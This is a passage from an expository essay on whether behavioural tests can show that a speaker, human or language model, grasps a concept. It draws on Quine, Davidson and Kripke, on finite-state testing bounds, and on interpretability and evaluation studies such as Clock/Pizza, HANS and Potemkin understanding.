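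In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine made reference seem uncertain by imagining a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. She could translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit". Pointing to an ear and then a foot and asking whether they are the same gavagai wouldn't settle which is right, because she also has to translate the word for "same", and it might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as". In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" referred to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, but the sentence was still true in exactly the same possible circumstances.

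This case is harder to expose than Clara's, because a permutation also applies to any new word a tester introduces, and even to "refers". One reply is that "London" stands for London because of a causal connection between the city and our use of its name. Putnam answered that the sceptic can reinterpret "causal connection" as well. Many philosophers think this misses the point, since they hold that the connection itself fixes what the word stands for, whatever "causal connection" may mean. David Lewis replied instead that the best interpretation gives words natural, uncontrived things to stand for as far as possible, and being in England is less contrived than having a partner in England.

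Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, examines these arguments in detail and thinks they threaten only some theories of meaning, above all those on which the best overall interpretation of a language determines the facts about meaning. He also finds that they fail in some settings, such as a theory on which a sentence expresses a structured proposition. If London itself is part of what "London is in England" expresses, swapping it for Sydney changes the proposition even though the sentence stays true.

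If meaning is inferential role, the permutation doesn't change meaning, because every inference from one sentence to another is still good. The step from seeing a fox to saying "There's a fox" is also unchanged, since the sentence is true in the same circumstances. Someone who thinks that meaning is reference may say that the meanings have changed, but no behavioural test could show it. The argument also gives two descriptions of one speaker, who would still fly to London if she wanted to see London, rather than describing two different speakers. Any reason it gives to suspect a language model of having different concepts is therefore equally a reason to suspect a person.

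### Two procedures for the same sums

Researchers can look inside trained networks for a difference in how they draw the inferences. Networks that learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where three hours after ten is one, have become a standard example. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a face with 59 numbers and found two procedures that give the same answers, which they called Clock and Pizza.

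Both procedures start by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. On a twelve-hour face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees, measured clockwise from the top. The Clock procedure adds these angles to get 390 degrees, which is 30 degrees past a full turn, and the number at 30 degrees is 1. Earlier researchers had found this procedure in trained networks.

The Pizza procedure finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which is usually inside the circle. For 10 and 3, this point is on a line through the centre at 15 degrees. Every other pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line, though some midpoints, such as that of 6 and 7, are on the other side of the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to. The areas closest to each line look like slices of pizza. The procedure fails when the two numbers are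 directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line.

| Sum | Clock: total angle | Pizza: line through the midpoint | Distance of the midpoint from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 390° = 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 390° = 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 240° | none | 0 |

With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite cause similar trouble. The networks work around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is far apart on one circle is closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a Clock network with three circles got them all right.

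The two networks also differ in how strongly they favour their answers. A network gives every possible answer $c$ a score, and the highest score wins. If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores from one circle are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

Both are highest when $c$ is the correct answer. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. A Clock network would give the right answer a score of 1 for both 6 + 7 and 10 + 3, but a Pizza network would give it 0.97 for 6 + 7 and 0.26 for 10 + 3.

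In one test, Zhong and colleagues compared how much the right answer's score varied among pairs of numbers the same distance apart with how much it varied among all pairs. A low ratio suggests a Pizza network, because the distance then explains most of the variation. The ratio was 0.17 for one network and 0.85 for the other. In a second test, they measured whether small changes to the network's internal representations of the two numbers affected the scores in the same way, as they should in a Pizza network, which begins by averaging the two representations. The similarity was 99% in the first network and 33% in the second.

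The second test requires access to the network's internals, but the first uses only its outputs. A tester who sees only the final answers can't tell Clock from Pizza, but one who also sees the scores often can, just as a teacher can learn how a child does sums by noticing which ones make her hesitate. So Clock and Pizza behave identically only if we count nothing but the final answers as behaviour.

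McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number down to an evenly spaced set, and only one number below 91 is in both sets. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but the networks do something similar with fuzzier sets. Each group of neurons responds to numbers that are close together on one of the circles, and only the right answer gets strong support from all the groups.

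McCracken and colleagues tested this on networks of several designs with one to four layers. In nearly all of them, a simple wave pattern described the first layer's neurons well, and the number of different circles grew only with the logarithm of the size of the face, as their theory predicted. They compare the two procedures to programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their data differently. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes such networks in another way, as taking a majority vote among waves of different frequencies.

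Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the Clock procedure occurs naturally in practice. They found the same flat disc of midpoints in the first layer of both the Clock and the Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples. When they trained hundreds more of each design, neither of the 2023 tests always separated the two, but their statistics still show a strong difference between the designs on the second test. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) still use the distinction in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, where they checked their networks for the Pizza procedure and did not find it.

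Sager and colleagues distinguish the algorithm (the calculation with angles) from the circuit (the way the neurons carry it out). By changing how the network learned, they got the same algorithm to run on the equivalent of 154 or 254 of the 256 neurons in a layer, with 99.8% and 97.6% accuracy on new sums respectively. The networks with the smaller circuits then learned subtraction about twice as fast, mainly by using neurons that had been nearly idle. So two networks can give nearly the same answers by the same algorithm and still learn a new task at different speeds.

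Whether Clock and Pizza have different inferential roles depends on what a role consists of. If it consists of steps from one statement to another, such as from "The meeting starts at ten and lasts three hours" to "It ends at one", they have the same role. If it consists of transitions between inner states, the answer depends on how finely we describe those states, and McCracken and colleagues describe them at a different level from Zhong and colleagues. Inferentialists who think that the process matters rarely say which level they mean. Block's argument doesn't help them choose, because neither procedure is close to looking up answers in a table.

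A coarser description of how a model works is sometimes more useful. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a single circuit that researchers found in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit adds numbers and also works out which month is six months after August and which day is five days after Wednesday. A model with a separate circuit for each task might answer all the same questions, but the shared circuit gives us a reason to expect right answers to new questions about addition. For predicting those answers, it hardly matters whether the circuit uses the "clock" or the "pizza" algorithm.

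### Davidson's argument against hidden schemes

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a difference in concepts that no interpretation could reveal. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he equates having different conceptual schemes with having languages that can't be translated into each other. He then considers whether translation could fail totally or partially.

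Davidson thinks that if we could translate nothing that some creatures uttered, we would have no grounds for calling it speech. We need to know what people believe to find out what they mean, and vice versa, so we can only get started by assuming that they are right about most things, at least by our lights. Once we have interpreted them this way, we have already found a great deal of agreement.

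If we can translate most of what people say, we can describe the remaining differences between us as differences in concepts or in beliefs. Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for boats that we call ketches. We usually choose whichever reading makes better sense of the other things he says and does. Davidson thinks that where the evidence leaves it open, there is no further fact about whether the friend's concepts or his beliefs differ from ours.

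Davidson's view fits permuted reference well. He accepted that different assignments of reference can serve equally well, and compared them to measuring the same temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. His view fits Carnap's detectives less neatly, because an interpreter who attends only to the inferences they draw will find no difference between them, but one who also notices what they deny and whom they stop investigating will find one. Davidson would say that interpretation had revealed this difference, so the case is not a counterexample to his view.

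I think Davidson's critics' best reply is that what exists need not depend on what we could recognise. Thomas Nagel made this reply in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could not understand the concepts that adults use in science, however hard they tried to interpret them. They would be wrong to conclude that no such concepts exist, and we may be in the same position towards minds more capable than ours.

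Nagel's example shows that concepts can be beyond a particular interpreter's reach. It doesn't show that two speakers could have different concepts and the same behaviour, because the adults in it would behave very differently from the children. Clara is a better example. As long as she talks only about arithmetic, an interpreter would naturally but wrongly take her for a classical mathematician. Davidson can reply that a richer conversation would correct the mistake. His principle then survives, but only because it covers every conversation Clara could have, including ones in words that nobody has invented yet. A tester who has found no difference between two speakers so far therefore can't use the principle to conclude that there is none.

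## How much a finite set of questions can show

Any test contains finitely many questions, and two speakers who answer all of them alike may still differ on the next one. For simple machines, computer scientists know exactly when a finite test can rule this out, and it depends on how large the mimic could be.

### "Plus" and "quus"

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke imagines that he has never added numbers as large as 57. He works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer should be 5, because by "+" he always meant "quus". Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives the definition, which in symbols is

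$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every sum he has done so far fits quus as well as it fits addition.

A tester could catch a speaker who used "+" for quus by asking for 68 + 57, but would have to know to ask for that sum. Whatever sums the tester chooses, some other rule will also fit the answers, as with Wittgenstein's pupil, whose case Brandom used against reducing rules to regularities.

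Kripke's own conclusion is stronger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), his sceptic challenges the idea that there are facts about what words mean, as well as our evidence for them. Kripke argues that even everything a speaker is disposed to say does not settle which rule she follows. Her dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are so long that she would die before reaching the end. A rule that departs from addition only for those numbers agrees with addition on every answer she is disposed to give. One could reply that she would give the right sum if she had a bigger brain and lived long enough. Kripke answers that nobody knows what a person would say in that condition, and that stipulating that she would still be carrying out her intention to add assumes what we wanted to explain.

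A tester who could ask every possible question would solve the problem of finite evidence but not Kripke's problem. But Kripke's problem arises for people as much as for language models. A tester looking for a partial mimic only has to deal with the problem of finite evidence.

### Two machines that count negations

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states. Each input either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and its answer depends only on the state it ends up in. Suppose we ask such a machine whether p follows from p preceded by some number of negations. In classical logic, p follows from "not not p" but not from "not p", and in general it follows if the number of negations is even.

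A knower needs only two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", and each "not" switches it to the other state. It answers "follows" in "even" and "doesn't follow" in "odd".

A mimic could have eleven states, numbered 0 to 10. It starts in state 0, and each "not" moves it to the next state until it reaches state 10, where it stays. Its builder has assigned the right answer to each of states 0 to 9, and the answer "follows" to state 10.

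| Negations | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knower | yes | no | yes | … | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Mimic | yes | no | yes | … | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The mimic is right about ten negations by luck, because ten is even. The machines first differ at eleven. (Most people would lose count well before that, so a human knower might do worse than the mimic unless she could write things down.)

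Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011), in *Remarks on Separating Words*, state the general result. If two machines with $m$ and $n$ states differ at all, they differ on some input of length at most

$$m + n - 2,$$

and no smaller bound holds for all machines. With 2 and 11 states the bound is 11, so this mimic goes undetected for as long as a machine of its size can.

To see why the bound holds, put the thirteen states of the two machines together and sort them into groups by the answers they lead to:

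1. Without any further input, there are two groups, the states that answer "follows" and the states that answer "doesn't follow".
2. If we also look at the answers after one more "not", state 10 separates from the rest of its group, because it answers "follows" again and the others don't.
3. After two more, state 9 separates, since it leads to state 10. After three more, state 8 does, and so on.
4. No length can be skipped. If two states first come apart after five more inputs, then some pair of states one step further on first comes apart after four. So each additional input separates at least one new group until no more separations are possible.
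5. We began with two groups and can't have more than thirteen, so there are at most eleven rounds of separation. With $m + n$ states, there are at most $m + n - 2$.

In this example, each round separates just one state. The last round separates the mimic's state 0 from the knower's "even", which are the two machines' starting states.

A mimic can follow a repeating pattern of its own instead of copying correct answers one by one and then breaking down. In *Minimal DFAs Witnessing Language Inequivalence*, Martens (2026) describes two looping machines, the first with four states and the second with five. The first rejects 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on, and the second rejects 0, 4, 7, 10 and so on. They first differ at 7, which is again exactly the bound. Martens adds that a general statement can sometimes express the difference more simply than an example. Here, the first machine accepts every odd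 number and the second doesn't.

### Why the mimic's size matters

If a tester knows that a speaker has at most eleven states, right answers about zero to eleven negations prove that the speaker will always be right. Without that knowledge, the same answers prove only that the speaker is a knower or has at least twelve states. Right answers up to a hundred negations would raise that minimum to 101 states.

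The mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, explains that the states an experimenter has found could always be part of a larger machine. Observation can therefore establish a minimum number of states but never a maximum. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, similarly explain that when an unknown machine is checked against a specification, even a very long test might never reach the faulty part unless the machine's number of states has a known limit.

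After a hundred right answers, the hypothesis that the speaker is a knower is much simpler than the hypothesis that the speaker is a mimic, because it needs two states rather than 101. Fields accepts that scientists need hypotheses of this kind. Moore's theorem only means that the observations don't prove them. How much simplicity should count also depends on the speaker's history. A pupil who has had a lesson on negation is probably not a 101-state mimic, but a machine built to pass the test might be.

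### How the number of tests grows

In 1978, an engineer at Bell Laboratories worked out how to build a conclusive test once somebody has set a limit on size. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, wanted to find errors in the design of software, but the method also works for testing a speaker against a knower. Suppose that the knower has $n$ states and the speaker at most $m$. Each test then has three parts:

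- It begins with inputs that take the knower to one of its states or through one of its transitions, and the tests together cover all of them.
- It continues with up to $m - n$ further inputs, in every possible combination, in case the speaker has extra states.
- It ends with inputs that show which of the knower's states the speaker's present state resembles.

In the negation example, the opening part needs at most two negations, and at most nine more follow, because $11 - 2 = 9$. The last part needs no input, since the answer already distinguishes "even" from "odd". The test therefore has twelve questions, one for each number of negations from zero to eleven.

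Chow tried the method on real designs with pencil and paper. One module of a process-control system had five states and four kinds of input, and took 48 tests averaging three inputs each. The tests revealed a subtle error that some standard ways of choosing tests could have missed. But Chow had assumed that the correct design had no more states than the one he was checking, which removes the middle part of the test.

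With extra states, the number of tests grows very quickly. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* puts the worst-case length of a test for a machine with $n$ states and $k$ kinds of input at about

$$k^{\,m-n+1}\, n^3.$$

The length of these tests grows exponentially only with the number of extra states, so *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) still describes them as far more efficient than trying every input.

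With one kind of input, $k$ is 1 and the exponent makes no difference. If the questions can also contain "it is true that", which doesn't change the answer, the knower still needs only two states, but a conclusive test against mimics with up to eleven states now takes 3,071 questions. With ten operators, some of which reverse the answer and some of which don't, the test takes about 21 billion questions.

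A mimic can work like a combination lock. With nine extra states, it can answer wrongly only after one particular sequence of ten operators. If there are ten operators to choose from, there are ten billion such sequences, and a tester who can't look inside the mimic has to try them all. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty, and treats exponential growth in the number of tests as unavoidable.

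A tester can replace the limit on total size with a limit on how many further inputs it takes to reach any state from those the tester already knows how to reach. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) considers machines within this second limit, which can have exponentially more states than the knower. In the example with ten operators, the same 21 billion questions would expose a mimic with as many as two billion states, provided that no state took more than nine further operators to reach. To rely on this result, the tester has to know that the speaker meets that limit.

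Neither kind of limit helps much with a language model. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and can read 1,000 of them at once. If we count each text it could have read as a state, it has about $10^{4699}$ states, and some are 1,000 tokens from the start. Many of these states may be equivalent, but a tester can't find that out from a finite number of answers. Physics also limits the size of any speaker, as in Shieber's calculation about memorising machines, but that limit is too large to help in planning a test.

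### What random questions show

A tester who can't limit the size of a mimic can still estimate how often a speaker goes wrong. Suppose that the tester draws 300 questions at random from a large collection, and the speaker answers all of them correctly. If the speaker were wrong about 1% of the collection, the chance of this would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

or slightly less than one in twenty. Higher error rates would make it even less likely. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, $N$ right answers and no wrong ones put the error rate below about $3/N$, so getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions.

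A speaker who was wrong at least 1% of the time would pass the test less than one time in twenty. That doesn't make it 95% probable that a speaker who passes is wrong less than 1% of the time, because that probability also depends on how likely we thought this was before the test.

The calculation requires no assumptions about the speaker's inner states, but it applies only to questions drawn in the same way as those in the test. If a tester draws numbers of negations between 0 and 10, the eleven-state mimic will never make a mistake. If the tester draws them between 0 and 100, the mimic will be wrong about 45 of the 101 numbers, and its chance of answering even ten questions correctly is about 0.3%. The combination lock would almost certainly pass a test of 300 random sequences of ten operators, and the statistical conclusion would be true of it, because it is wrong about only one sequence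 in ten billion.

A tester can't draw questions so that every number of negations is equally likely, because there are infinitely many numbers. Whatever method the tester uses, there is some number of negations that a drawn question has less than a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding. A mimic that goes wrong only beyond that number has an error rate below one in a million, even though it is wrong about infinitely many questions. With ordinary words, the problem is that nobody has a list of all the questions one could ask about, for example, vixens, so testers draw from whatever collection they have.

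### A hundred copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) shows how much the choice of a collection of questions can matter. The experiment trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". All the copies started from the same pretrained network and used the same training examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the small final layer that chose the answer.

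McCoy and colleagues first tested the copies on 9,815 new questions from the same source as the training examples. Every copy got between 83.6% and 84.8% right. Pairs of copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average, and all 100 copies answered 6,526 of them correctly.

The researchers then used HANS, a collection of questions designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This gives the right answer for "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", but the wrong one if the second sentence is "The authors supported the tourists". On HANS, a model only has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, so guessing would get half the answers right.

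| Questions | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training examples | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Passive sentence, inference good | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Passive sentence, inference bad | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subject and object swapped, inference bad | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" added, inference bad | 4% | 41% | 76% |

The copies accepted nearly all inferences from passive sentences, good or bad. A tester who asked only about the good ones would have thought that every copy understood passive sentences almost perfectly. This is a practical reason to test bad inferences too.

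The swapped sentences are more worrying for a tester, because the copies' results on them varied so much. One copy got every case wrong, treating "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer visited the doctor", for example, while another got about two thirds right. Nobody could have predicted this from their scores on the ordinary questions. Nearly 10,000 questions are enough to measure a score very precisely, but only for questions from the same source.

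Later researchers found that the difference was partly systematic. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 copies by whether gradual changes to its weights could turn one copy into another without making it much worse along the way. This produced essentially the same two groups as sorting the copies by their scores on word-overlap questions. The higher-scoring group used sentence structure, while the other treated a sentence more like a bag of words.

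McCoy and colleagues contrast their copies with children, who hear very different sentences but arrive at similar rules of grammar. This may be why a short test usually works for people. When a child answers a few questions about "visited" correctly, we assume that she will go on as other children have. The copies of BERT had much more in common with each other than two children do, yet the assumption failed for them. They were small models by today's standards, so their scores don't show what current models can do. But the risk of relying on questions from a single source does not depend on a model's size.

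### Valid directions without a coherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) look for a better way to choose the questions. They begin with a game that shows how little a model may need to know to give acceptable answers. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and a move is legal unless the column is full. A model that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

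Checking one move at a time therefore reveals very little. Vafa and colleagues used the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about finite-state machines from the 1950s. Two sequences of inputs count as equivalent if the same continuations are acceptable after both. By the theorem, a finite-state machine can recognise the acceptable sequences exactly when there are finitely many classes of equivalent sequences, and the smallest such machine has one state for each class. For example, "not not" is equivalent to no negation at all, and there are only two classes, so the knower needs only two states.

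This suggested two measures:

- *Compression* tests whether a model treats equivalent sequences alike. The tester takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The eleven-state mimic fails this for zero and ten negations, because one more "not" changes its answer in the first case but not in the second.
- *Distinction* tests whether a model treats different states differently. The tester finds the shortest continuations that are acceptable from one state and not from the other. *Recall* is the share of these that the model also treats as acceptable from only that state. *Precision* is the share of the differences drawn by the model that are real.

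Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to models they had trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They took the start and end points of real journeys and generated turn-by-turn directions in three ways, using the shortest routes, the shortest routes after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and random wanderings. Each model's training data contained only the start, the destination and a sequence of directions such as "north, east, east", from which it learned to predict the next direction.

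The models did very well by ordinary standards. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they gave for new pairs of places were valid, and 97% of those from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. The models did worse on the new measures. The last column below shows how many routes were still valid when the researchers replaced one turn in ten with another legal turn chosen at random, as if the driver had met a detour.

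| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

A compression score of 0.10 means that when two routes led to the same corner on the way to the same destination, the model treated them as equivalent only about one time in ten. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's directions implied. Even for the model trained on random routes, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they drew a map from correct directions with random errors added at the model's error rate, it was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's mistakes were not just random slips.

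Some of the low distinction scores may understate what the models learned. Vafa and colleagues counted a turn as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1%. A model trained on shortest routes may give less than that to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, even if it has learned that the street is there. This doesn't explain the model's poor compression, because the shortest way on from a corner is the same however the driver got there. But a model can compress poorly and still navigate well. The model trained on random routes failed the compression test on half the pairs, yet all its routes were valid with detours at one turn in ten, and 74% were valid with three turns in four replaced at random.

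The researchers also tested eight general-purpose language models on a problem closer to inferential roles. Three people sit in three seats, and each statement rules out some of the possible arrangements. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so any further statement compatible with one is compatible with the other. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements left only one arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. The models often accepted different further statements after premises that left the same arrangements possible. The models are now old, and each result comes from only 100 samples, but a speaker who knew the roles of the words would do this only by oversight.

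To use these measures in full, a tester needs a finite-state machine that gives the right answers, and nobody has one for "vixen". Compression is easier to adapt because it requires only pairs of premises we already know are equivalent, such as "x is a vixen" and "x is a female fox". The tester can then look for any continuation that a speaker accepts after one premise and rejects after the other, without first deciding which answer is right. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues instead examined how models extend what they learn from a small amount of new training.

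## What language models' right and wrong answers show

A speaker who can define a word but can't reason with it knows at most part of its inferential role. Researchers have looked for such partial mimics by comparing how well language models define words with how well they use them. The models have often been much worse at using them. This result needs careful interpretation, because people who plainly understand a word also make mistakes.

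### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It did so correctly, but when they asked it to write in that scheme, it used words that didn't rhyme. It then correctly identified them as not rhyming. The researchers call such failures "potemkins", after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

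They tested seven models on 32 concepts, of which 12 were literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 came from game theory and 11 were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model had four tasks:

- *Defining* the concept.
- *Classifying* examples as instances of it or not. Economics students wrote the examples for game theory, and psychologists judged which biases appeared in 40 posts from an internet forum.
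- *Generating* an instance that met extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity".
- *Editing* an example to make it an instance or to stop it being one, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

The models' definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The table counts wrong answers only for concepts that the model had defined correctly.

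| Task | All models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generating | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

Mancoridis and colleagues give the first figure as 0.55. They doubled the classification error rate so that 1 would represent guessing, since guesses at a yes-or-no question are wrong half the time.

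### Why a few questions are enough for people

A teacher can usually find out whether a pupil understands haikus by asking a few questions, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A pupil who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make the same mistake when defining haikus and when writing them.

Mancoridis and colleagues express this mathematically. Let an interpretation $f$ of a concept assign 1 to everything it counts as a valid use of the concept and 0 to everything else. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if

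$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*,$$

and no smaller part of $S$ would do.

Suppose that everyone who misunderstands haikus either thinks the middle line has eight syllables or thinks any three-line poem is a haiku. Then a single question about the length of the middle line is a keystone, because only people who understand haikus will answer "seven". A speaker who answers "seven" but accepts any three-line poem about nature as a haiku would also pass, because no person in the example misunderstands haikus this way and the question was not designed to detect it. A benchmark made for people is therefore valid for a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways that people do. This assumption rules out misunderstandings that the benchmark would miss, just as a limit on the number of states rules out faulty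 machines that would pass a test of simple machines.

An experiment called the number game provides some direct evidence against the assumption. People see a few numbers and judge whether another number is likely to belong with them. *CogGym* (2026), a large comparison of human and machine thinking, reports that only 18% of 11 people thought 41 likely to belong with 15, 39 and 35. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in every run, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd. The people seem to have given weight to the fact that the first three numbers were all in the teens and thirties. Neither answer is a mistake, but a test that relied on how people extend a pattern would misjudge these models. The case was chosen to illustrate severe disagreement, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

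### How far the results can be trusted

The study has no human baseline. The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* argues that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They simulated stricter tests, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to count as understanding a concept, and found that passing these made its later answers only modestly more reliable. The post also argues that doubling the error rates inflates them. But it halves the rates for generating and editing as well as for classifying, although Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the rate for classifying, so its table understates the models' error rates on the other two tasks.

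Some of the tasks required more than understanding the concept. A model that wrote a good analogy but left out "gravity" had failed to follow an instruction, which is different from misunderstanding analogies. One condition for symmetric games is impossible to meet if taken literally, because it requires all the numbers in the two players' combined payoffs to be different, and in a symmetric game each player's payoffs are a copy of the other's.

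Classifying examples makes fewer extra demands, and the results depend heavily on the subject. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, misclassified 9% of the examples from game theory, 20% of the literary ones and 41% of the psychological ones. A calculation can settle whether a game is zero-sum, but the standard for the psychological examples was a majority vote among three psychologists on, for example, whether somebody complaining about a girlfriend showed "naive cynicism". Some of the models' errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the psychologists.

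Another test in the study doesn't require anyone to decide what is correct. The researchers asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, and later asked each model, in a separate conversation, to classify what it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 2% and OpenAI's o3-mini 1.5%. A speaker with a consistent but mistaken idea of slant rhyme would pass, so the test detects incoherence, not misunderstanding. The large differences between models suggest that GPT-4o's incoherence isn't typical of language models.

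In a third test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. 31% of the grades differed from what was expected, and o3-mini did no better than average. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked its answer as wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because they didn't count wrong answers that the model approved. It is more clearly a lower bound on mistakes, since people who know what a third cousin is can also miscount generations.

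### Results from 2026

Later studies still find gaps between describing and doing, at least in smaller models. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two of OpenAI's small models in games where competing sellers choose locations. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in about 30% of cases and never carried one out. GPT-5-mini described one in 37% of cases and carried one out in 18.5%. With different instructions, GPT-5-mini's two rates were both 25.9%, and the paper says the gap had closed. But the rates were equal only overall. In 14.8% of cases the model still described a correct strategy without following it, according to the paper's figures, so it must have acted correctly without a correct description about as often.

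*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply a rule consistently once they seem to have found it. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule, such as "recolour whatever is inside the box", and apply it to new grids. The researchers made 1,600 puzzles, each with ten new grids. The most accurate model got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

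If a model had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of puzzles, since $0.635^{10} \approx 0.011$. If it either knew a puzzle's rule and applied it without error or got every grid wrong, it would solve all ten in 63.5% of puzzles. The actual result is between the two. In some puzzles the model seems to have the right rule, and in many others it has a rule that works only for some grids or it applies the right one unreliably. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so the strongest models of late 2026 may be more consistent.

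van Duijn and colleagues place the Potemkin result among other evidence that models have nearly mastered the form of language, while their understanding in use is "real but uneven". That is a fair description of these results too. It leaves open whether the unevenness comes from gaps in the models' knowledge of what words mean or from something else.

### The reversal curse

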